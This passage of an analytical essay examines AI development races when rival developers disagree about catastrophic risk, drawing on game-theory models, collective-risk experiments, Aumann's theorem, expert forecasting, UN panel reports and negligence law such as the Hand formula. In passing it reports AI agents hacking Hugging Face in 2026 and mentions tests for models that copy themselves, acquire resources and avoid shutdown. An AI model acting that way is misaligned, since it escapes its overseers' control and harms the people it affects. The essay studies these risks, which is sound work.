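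This also makes it hard to infer developers' beliefs from their behaviour. When everyone moves at the same pace, an outsider can't tell which developer set it and which ones are following against their better judgement. Real developers will not match each other so exactly, since speed costs money, and Polborn notes that when it does, players who value winning much less may move more slowly.

### The unilateralist's curse

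A low estimate of risk can decide the outcome even when nobody is competing. Suppose several well-meaning actors can each do something irreversible on their own, and each honestly judges whether it is a good idea. If they disagree, it happens as soon as the most optimistic of them goes ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, to the AI race and credits Nick Bostrom and colleagues with coining the name in 2016.

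Suppose five developers have each finished a system that is too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, that chance would be 65%. This holds even if none of them is greedy or unusually careless. If release required three of the five to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%.

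These numbers apply only if the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or wrong together. The chance of a mistaken release would be 10% for five developers, just as it is for one, and voting wouldn't help. Real developers share many methods and read the same papers, so their actual risk is probably somewhere between these two cases.

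Better judgement helps most when every developer improves. If all five cut their error rate from 10% to 2%, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 41% to under 10%. If only four do, it falls to 17%, and the developer that didn't improve accounts for more than half of that remaining risk.

### Whether fear of catastrophe slows a race

If an optimist can start a race, one might hope that a frightening enough danger would stop it. Tan argues that it wouldn't. Two players are close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Deploying it costs *I*, and it is safe with probability *q*. If it is safe, the first to deploy gets the whole prize *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is not, both suffer a loss *D*. The choice looks like this:

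- Deploy first: *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- Let the rival deploy: −(1 − *q*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether the player or its rival deploys, so it cancels. A player who expects the rival to deploy otherwise will therefore deploy whenever *qV* is more than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. Take *q* = 80%, *V* = 30, *D* = 100 and *I* = 10. Deploying is worth −6, so a player with no rival would not deploy. But letting the rival deploy is worth −20, so a player with a rival would deploy first.

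Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers it runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, which makes more deployments irrational but doesn't prevent any of them.

The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the most important option, which is for both players to wait. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes deployment safer, so mutual waiting could be worth a lot. He replies that his model concerns a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration as given. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that waits can expect to survive. His result is best read as a warning about what happens once rivals no longer expect each other to wait. A gap in their beliefs about the risk makes that more likely, since a developer that knows its rival puts the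 risk at 2% has good reason to expect the rival to keep racing.

Tan also considers players who each think their own system is safer than the other's. This adds a "saviour premium" of *D*(*q*<sub>self</sub> − *q*<sub>rival</sub>) to the case for deploying. If a player in the example above is 80% confident in its own system and 70% confident in its rival's, the premium is 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment. The player would then deploy a system of almost no value to keep the rival from going first, and this incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe it fears.

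So the developer that sets the pace could also be very worried, but mostly about its rivals. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest. Each knows its own safety work from the inside and its rivals' mainly by reputation, which may lead it to overrate its own. A credible check showing that a rival is just as competent would remove the premium. If the check showed that the rival was worse, the premium would grow, which is a drawback of checking competence.

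Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, because in their model the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses for safety can still win, and there is no catastrophe if it does, so its care lowers the risk even when its rival is racing. How much this matters depends on *C*, the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for *C*. Above about 1.6, each state will pause if its rival does. Above about 8.9, each will pause even if its rival races. Between these values the states are in a trust dilemma, and below 1.6 they both race. Both thresholds fall if losing is less of a disaster.

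Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs to future work, but the thresholds suggest what would happen if beliefs differed. A state that puts *C* at 5 would pause if its rival thought the same, but it would race against a rival that puts *C* at 1, since that rival would race regardless. A state that puts *C* at 10 would pause even if its rival raced. An optimistic rival would therefore draw a moderately worried state into the race, while a very worried state would drop out and leave the optimist to race alone, as the pessimist did when each developer's risk was independent.

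*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which is also more hopeful than Tan, models two firms whose capabilities can outrun safety research, which advances at a steady rate. The further capabilities get ahead, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race, and they cannot sustain joint restraint if they start level. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. Two firms could easily disagree about which of these situations the same technology puts them in, and the one that saw little danger would see no point in holding back.

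Fear restrains a developer to the extent that its own care still reduces the danger or persuades its rival to be careful. In Tan's endgame, its care does neither. Gan's calibration covers an intermediate case, in which three developers each add to a common danger. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a speed limit that binds all three would reduce it to about 6%. If racing carries a 25% chance, the limit would reduce it to about 4%. The limit cuts the risk by 69 percentage points in the first case and 21 in the second, so a developer that believes the 25% figure has much less reason to accept it.

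Developers race equally fast at 75% and at 25% in this calibration only because Gan adjusts the strength of the competition in each case to make them do so, so their equal speed doesn't show that fear of catastrophe has no effect. His figures for a single cautious developer are more informative. At the 75% level, if one of the three all but stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

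Better safety research also lowers the risk less than it could, because developers respond by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 66%. If all developers had kept to the same speed, it would have fallen to 63%.

### What rivals know about each other's progress

The best-known model of an AI race, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, is about knowledge of capabilities rather than beliefs about danger. Each team gives up some of its capability for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains the model's measure of hostility, "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. In the model, when teams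 are hostile enough, the danger rises as they learn more about one another's capabilities.

This depends on the slightest lead being decisive. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a race whose outcome depends partly on luck. They found that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners when they learn that they are close. The second effect is larger only when small leads matter a great deal. Otherwise, openness about capabilities makes everyone safer.

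Emery and colleagues also allow for harm from the losing side's system, which seems realistic, since a developer that comes second still has a powerful system. Under this assumption, the danger is higher, partly because the side that is behind cuts more corners and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions. A developer cannot infer from any of this how dangerous its rival thinks the technology is. Sharing evidence of danger, rather than of progress, might narrow the gap between their beliefs.

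### Games played for real money

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people will pay to avert a shared loss, usually with climate change in mind. The best-known experiment is by Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Six players each started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

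At 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target, and the other five only just missed it. "All groups should have made it," Milinski told the news agency IPS, which reported that some players had stopped paying in the hope that others would make up the difference. At the two lower probabilities, groups generally failed.

Those failures may have been reasonable. A player whose group shares the cost equally pays €20 and keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. At 10%, the group does better on average by paying nothing. A developer that thinks the risk is low sees itself in this position.

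The players knew exactly how much safety they needed. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players don't know this. They found that when people knew where the dangerous threshold lay, collective action to stay clear of it was "virtually assured", even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. Each player could then hope that contributing a little less would be enough, whereas with an exact threshold the group fails without every contribution.

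The amount of uncertainty matters too. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that collective action would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their experiment strongly supported this. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and groups did especially badly when they were not given odds for where it might be. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

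AI looks like the hard case because nobody knows how capable a misaligned system must be before people can no longer control it, and there are no agreed odds. The experiments come closest to testing disagreement about risk when players aren't given the odds and have to estimate them. Milinski and colleagues told every player the odds, so they didn't test how a group behaves when one member puts the danger at 2% and another puts it at 20%.

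The games differ from AI development in other ways that probably make cooperation look too easy. Players gained nothing by getting ahead of each other. If one of the six paid nothing, the other five could make up for it by giving €24 each, whereas a careful developer can't make up for a rival that releases a dangerous system. Every €2 contributed also bought €2 worth of safety, so nobody who meant to contribute could do it badly, and the games don't test the competence gap. The players were also students or volunteers risking €40, who are very different from boards and governments with lawyers, shareholders and years to negotiate.

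Experiments and models that include a race tend to assume that a disaster harms only the developers who took the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses such a model. In it, unsafe behaviour still spreads at any chance of disaster between 33% and 78% if ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, although everyone would be better off being safe.

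*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human players in a similar race, in which an unsafe choice raised only the player's own risk of a setback. Players' unsafe choices were explained partly by their willingness to take risks, but also by early habits, reactions to the opponent and the fear of falling behind. Those players could protect themselves by being careful. A careful player doesn't have that protection when the loss is shared, so the pressure to keep up may well be stronger.

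## Whether rivals can bring their estimates together

A developer that comes to share its rivals' fear of a catastrophe has its own reason to slow down, so persuasion would be the simplest remedy for a disagreement about risk. A well-known theorem suggests that persuasion should work, at least among honest and rational people.

### Aumann's theorem and its conditions

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start with the same beliefs, and their estimates of some probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

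Suppose two developers both start with a 10% estimate that a new training method produces models with hidden aims. Each runs its own test, which raises an alarm 80% of the time if the method is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. The first developer gets an alarm and goes up to 31%, while the second gets none and drops to 3%. They then tell each other their estimates but not their test results. Each can work out the other's test result from the estimate. One alarm and one all-clear cancel out, so both return to 10%. If both had got alarms, both would have gone from 31% to 64%, so the estimate they agree on doesn't have to lie between their separate estimates.

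Real rivals often start from different beliefs. If one developer starts at 20% and the other at 2%, and both see the same two alarms from this test, the first arrives at 80% and the second at 25%, though both have reasoned correctly. The second would need two more alarms to reach 80%. Enough evidence will bring their estimates together, but only if they agree on what each result means. For real tests of hidden aims, nobody knows the false alarm rate precisely.

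Common knowledge is also hard to achieve when companies publish ratings such as "low" and keep any numbers to themselves. Private assurances don't quite create it. In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein described in 1989, two players sometimes gain by making a risky move together, but whoever makes it alone loses. Their computers exchange automatic confirmations that the time is right, but each message has a small chance of getting lost, so one player is always unsure whether the last message arrived. Rational players never make the joint move, however many confirmations come through. A public statement would solve this if both sides believed it.

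The theorem applies only if people state their real estimates, and a developer that gains when its rival slows down has a reason to exaggerate the risk. Suppose a developer has run no test and puts the risk at 10%. An alarm from a rival it knew to be honest would raise its estimate to 31%. But if it thinks the rival would claim an alarm half the time when there was none, the same warning raises its estimate only to 14%, even if the rival is telling the truth.

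### When a warning looks like a trick

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines how this suspicion affects two competing labs. Each lab has a private early warning system for danger, and decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab. In the model, the labs will not act together on evidence of imminent danger if the lab receiving the evidence suspects that the other has exaggerated it.

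The model contains what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold for the risk at which it would act, and even a compelling warning fails to trigger joint action. Even if a lab believes the warning, it may still judge the danger to be below its threshold.

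In the model, a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by selecting results that make a warning look more severe. Suppose a lab runs the test described above ten times and shares only one result, an alarm. Even if the method is safe, ten independent tests will produce at least one false alarm 89% of the time. A rival that suspects the lab would have reported any alarm and hidden the other results should raise its estimate of the risk only from 10% to about 11%. Rivals should also discount reassuring results that a company selects for publicity.

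The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. A developer has little reason to bluff if the rival could expose the bluff next month. This is a problem for AI, because a developer well ahead of the others will probably encounter dangerous behaviour first, when the others have no comparable model to test. The earliest warnings are therefore the hardest to believe. By the time rivals can check a warning, they would soon have found the problem themselves, and they are close enough to the leader to be tempted to cut corners, as Emery and colleagues found. The leader could help by sharing the test, or by letting a few outsiders run it on the leader's model, at some risk of revealing how the model works.

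*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows its tools from banking supervision, would give the sender less choice. Labs would have to publish their safety test results and incident counts. An alarm would go off if, for example, several labs crossed a danger threshold declared in advance, or if the same trick bypassed model safeguards at two or more labs. No company could raise an alarm alone to slow the others down. However, the alarm would come later than a warning from the first lab to see the problem, and someone would still have to check that the published results were complete.

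### Eight weeks of honest argument

People who aren't competing with each other might find it easier to bring their estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven, who were worried about AI, were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. They were recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the two groups read background material and argued on an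 online forum. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
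| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Forecasts on that question changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, which had become headline news with the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the forecasts barely changed.

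Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would change people's minds, most of which would be answered by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and judged the best of them by how much the answer would shift forecasts on average. One of the strongest was whether METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the worried participants would be reassured if it was no. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

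Most of the other strong questions mattered to only one group. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A research programme that satisfied one group could therefore fail to persuade the other.

Neither group expected general progress in AI to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Several systems reached that standard in 2025. A forecaster can apparently be ten years off about the Olympiad without having to revise their view of catastrophe much.

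Both groups would have learned a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. If the same is true of officials in Beijing, a warning from a Chinese laboratory will probably influence them more than the same warning from one in California.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. The sceptics also tended to distrust long theoretical arguments. Aumann's theorem does not cover groups whose starting beliefs differ in this way. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Test results can settle factual disputes, but they do little to resolve disputes over what counts as a catastrophe or how much risk is tolerable.

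The institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so they were probably less willing than most people to change their minds. But it also chose them for being collaborative, and they had moderators to keep the discussion civil and no product to sell. The directors of rival companies would have the same disagreements and also a motive to misrepresent their views.

### What joint scientific bodies agree on

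If people listen mostly to their own side, reports written by scientists from both sides may be more persuasive. One such effort, which later became the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its first publication, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), had contributions from 75 experts, including a panel nominated by the European Union, the United Nations and 30 countries, including the United States and China.

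The experts had full control over the report's content, but they disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI, according to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*. Opinions also differed on the risks of AI-enabled terrorism and mass unemployment, according to Computer Weekly. The experts broadly agreed that governments needed to understand the technology better. The report made no policy recommendations, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the governments had asked for none.

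In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. In July 2026 the panel reported that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members also wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act. Neither their summary nor their discussion of AI agents gives a probability of losing control. They do include a forecast, collected from economists, AI researchers and superforecasters, of what AI will add to American productivity by 2030, so they don't object to forecasts in general.

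The panel's rule for including findings may explain the omission. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said a finding needed broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% can both accept that there is no guarantee, but they could not both accept a single figure. Climate scientists have made their consensus reports easier to interpret by assigning probabilities to words, so that "likely" means at least 66%. The AI panel could borrow that scale, but its members would still have to agree on which word to use.

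Even without a numerical estimate, a joint report can turn a private worry into something close to common knowledge. The UN distributed this one to all 193 member states. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A Chinese official will be less likely to suspect a trick when an American counterpart says the same thing.

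The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is limited because its members speak only for themselves and its mandate excludes military AI, where the two governments probably trust each other least. Its evidence also suffers from selective disclosure. The panel notes that companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share.

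### Whether a shared incident changes minds

An alarming event might bring rivals' estimates together even if argument can't. One such event occurred in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In January, Amodei had said that geopolitical rivalry ruled out slowing down, but by September he and Altman both wanted to slow down. Anthropic also raised its risk rating over the summer. But Amodei was already among the most worried executives, and new models, rather than the hack, could explain the higher rating.

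The American government restricted foreigners' access to models in June, then moved to the White House accord and the talks with China in September. The accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Trump's cheerful remarks in November don't suggest much new alarm. China's September framework covers AI agents, but officials may well have started drafting it before the summer.

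None of these leaders gave a probability both before and after the incident, so nobody can say how far their estimates moved. Some precautions and diplomacy changed within months, but there is little sign that people who had thought the danger small now thought it large.

The same incident can widen the gap between two sides' estimates of catastrophic risk if they explain it differently. A worried observer sees agents pursuing an aim that nobody gave them, and thinks such an event twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. This raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 33%. A sceptic sees software that got out of a badly secured test, thinks the event only 1.2 times as likely, and goes from 1% to 1.2%. Both estimates rise, but the gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 32.

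The forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that a warning that might once have united a nation can now be "reframed, dismissed, or drowned in noise". *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, suggests that a disaster would probably lead to a shutdown only if people had already begun to worry. This fits the events of 2026 fairly well, since Amodei and Altman had both been warning about AI for years.

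An incident can also narrow the gap by leading worried people to lower their estimates. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023, three did so because governments and the public seemed to be paying attention. A firm response to an accident could have the same effect, even if no sceptics changed their minds.

### Agreeing on precautions without agreeing on the risk

Estimates may converge eventually, but probably not in time. The answer to one of the best questions from 2023 would close about a twentieth of the gap by 2030. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish a successor to its *Preliminary Report* in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs complete the takeoff, the period of rapid progress towards far more powerful AI, in 18 months, which leaves time for one or two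 annual reports. The panel warns that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

Rivals may still be able to agree on some precautions. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Not every sceptic will agree when precautions require large sacrifices. Suppose, as before, that winning is worth 0.5 and a catastrophe is a loss of 1, and that some precaution would halve the risk. For a developer that puts the risk at 25%, the precaution is worth 0.125, a quarter of the value of winning. For one that puts the risk at 1%, it is worth 0.005, a hundredth of the value of winning. Both will accept the precaution if it means giving up less than 0.005.

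Other precautions benefit the developer in different ways. A developer that can switch off its agents at once, and has someone reading their logs, is also better protected against theft and outages. Rendall and colleagues think that if one state found a way to handle the alignment problem and shared it, others would probably adopt it. A government could adopt it without first becoming as worried about misalignment as the state that found it.

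Rivals that cannot agree on the risk therefore need standards of care that don't depend on it. Such standards would cover what a developer does, such as whether it ran the tests it promised and whether it can stop a system that misbehaves. An inspector could check both without a risk estimate. The rivals' disagreement would still matter when they decided how strict to make the standards, because the less worried side would object to the cost sooner.

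## Telling negligence from bad faith

When a developer falls short of an agreed standard, its rivals will want to know why, since it makes sense to help if the developer made an honest mistake but not if it fell short deliberately to gain time. The two cases can look identical from outside, because in both a test is missing and the developer calls it an oversight.

### Four ways to fall short

| | What it means | What would point to it in a developer |
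|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | It tries to take enough care and fails | Its engineers ran the promised test but misread the results, and they correct the mistake once an outsider points it out |
| Negligence | It takes less care than a reasonable developer would, whatever it believed about the risk | Nobody has the job of reading its agents' alerts, although other developers employ someone to do it |
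| Recklessness | It knowingly runs an unreasonable risk | Its safety team warns in writing that a model may break out of a test, and a director reads the warning and starts the test anyway |
| Deliberate breach | It knowingly breaks a promise | It keeps two sets of records, or sends inspectors a different model from the one it releases |

These categories overlap. Incompetent developers are usually negligent as well, since a reasonable developer would hire people who can read the results. But bad faith and recklessness can occur separately. A developer may secretly train a larger model than a treaty allows and handle it with great care, or promise nothing and still be reckless. A careful developer can also have bad luck, in which case none of the four categories applies.

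Recklessness differs from negligence in what the person knew. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, a reckless person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should be aware of such a risk. Proving recklessness therefore requires evidence of what someone was thinking, such as an email or a witness. That evidence is hard to get in one's own country, and getting it from a rival's would usually take a spy or a defector. Showing negligence only requires comparing what the developer did with what it should have done.

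### The man who would chance it

Courts have long judged whether someone took enough care without deciding what that person believed. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. People disagreed about whether the hay's condition would cause a fire, but Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, but "in spite, or perhaps in consequence of this precaution", it caught fire and the cottages burned down.

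The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to be as cautious as a prudent man would have been, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, they said, he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The court refused. Chief Justice Tindal said that such a rule would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always been able to tell whether someone had been as careful as a prudent man.

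The judges don't seem to have believed that Menlove had done his best. That was his lawyers' argument, though accounts of the case sometimes suggest it was true. One judge thought that after five weeks of warnings, the only reason to change the verdict would be to increase the damages. Another took the remark about chancing it to mean that Menlove was thinking of his insurance. He looks more reckless than stupid, but Vaughan could win without proving either. A rival government worried about a foreign developer would like to be able to make its case the same way.

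A person's own judgement is also a poor standard because someone else may bear the losses. Menlove was insured and stood to lose little if the stack burned, so a choice that was sensible for him could still be terrible for his neighbour. The same is true of a developer if other people would bear most of the losses.

The comparison has one serious weakness. Tindal could say it was "well known" that badly stacked hay catches fire, and any juror could have told a prudent farmer from a careless one. Nobody has comparable experience with misaligned AI, so a jury of AI researchers might split over what a prudent developer would do.

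### How much care is enough

The American judge Learned Hand (1947) made the best-known attempt to answer that question in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after men from a tug had adjusted their ropes. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before the accident and later made up a story to explain his absence.

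Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the harm it will do if it does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

He did not put any numbers into the formula. He reasoned that with barges constantly being moved in a busy wartime harbour, careless work was likely enough that the owner should have kept a bargee aboard during working hours. He left open whether the bargee also had to be there at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

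Suppose a developer could prevent a $1 trillion loss by taking a precaution that costs $1 billion. If the probability of the loss is 0.01%, the expected loss is $100 million, and the developer has no duty to take the precaution. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the developer does have that duty, which begins at a probability of 0.1%. Two parties can apply the same formula in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, because the probability they already disagree about is the formula's *P*.

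When both estimates lie on the same side of the threshold, this matters less than it seems. The developers who put the risk at 2% and 20% in the earlier example would both have a duty to take this precaution. They would disagree only about precautions costing between $20 billion and $200 billion.

But precautions rarely remove a whole risk, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. In the 2023 experiment on persuasion, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% by the end, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $120 million by the sceptic's estimate and $20 billion by the worried participant's. The sceptic would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that the worried participant would insist on.

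Those participants were forecasting an existential catastrophe, for which $1 trillion is far too small a loss. If *L* is $1,000 trillion instead, the precaution is worth $120 billion even to the sceptic. But with a loss that large, a developer would also have to take the same $1 billion precaution if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by only one in a million, though not if it lowered it by one in ten million. Nobody can tell those two figures apart for an event that has never happened.

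The formula also includes everyone's losses, while a company has reason to count only its own. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that. If a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.5% probability, the expected loss to the world is $5 billion, so the company is negligent if it skips the $1 billion precaution. But its shareholders' expected loss is only $500 million, so the precaution would cost them more than it saves. A company can therefore agree with its rivals about the risk, calculate correctly, and still be negligent.

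Within one country, a judge or jury settles the argument by deciding what a reasonable person would have expected. The United States and China have no court that both accept on this subject, and neither would let the other's jury decide the value of *P*.

### Rules that leave out the probability

One way round this is to agree on fixed rules. A driver doing 80 where the limit is 60 is breaking the law, whatever she thinks of the danger. A rule for developers might forbid giving agents internet access during training, or require that a person can shut any system down within a minute. The parties still have to argue about risk when they write the rule, but they don't have to repeat the argument after every incident.

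Fixed rules can fail too. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Detailed rules also create loopholes, as they do in tax law, and AI changes quickly enough that a rule written for one generation of models may miss the main danger in the next. A developer could therefore pass every required test with a system that is clearly unsafe to release.

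Another approach is to look at what other developers do. Hand had considered this kind of comparison fifteen years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio. The sets on board belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. Only one coastal towing line equipped its tugs with radios.

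In *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), the court still held the owner liable. Hand thought that reasonable care is usually just common practice in a trade, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must have the last word. He didn't strictly need to go that far, because there was no settled custom to overrule. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, so the court only had to say that those with radios were right.

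Hand could say so without an exact probability because a radio was cheap and reliable. He also had unusually good evidence of what prudent people would have done, because four other tows had taken shelter in Delaware Bay that day. The masters who testified had heard the morning forecast or something like it, and Hand valued their decisions as the opinions of impartial experts, formed on the spot.

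The same reasoning would cover cheap precautions in AI. If one developer isolates its agents during tests and has someone read their logs, a rival can't defend itself by saying that the rest of the industry does neither. Industry custom should count for less here than in most trades, because competition can push every developer to take as few precautions as the least worried one.

The argument does not extend to expensive precautions. If one developer delays a model for six months and another does not, the second can say that the first was overcautious. The tug masters in Hand's case had no such disagreement, because the one who lost the barge with the outside tow said he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast.

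### Why states break treaties

Governments have had much the same argument about each other for decades, and political scientists who debate it take three main positions.

Chayes and Chayes think states usually intend to keep their treaties. A state doesn't have to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and once it has signed, its officials follow the rules mostly out of routine. When a state fails to comply, the most likely reasons are that the treaty is unclear, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the change takes time, and threats do little to address any of these.

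The argument about capacity is the most persuasive. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut pollution has to change what thousands of factories and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors, scientists and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of them. Most of the rest were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they couldn't do it without technical help. Rich states struggle too. Iraq's secret nuclear programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments presumably had both the will and the means to stop them. A government that promised to make its AI developers work safely would also have to change what companies do, and few of its officials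 understand those companies' work.

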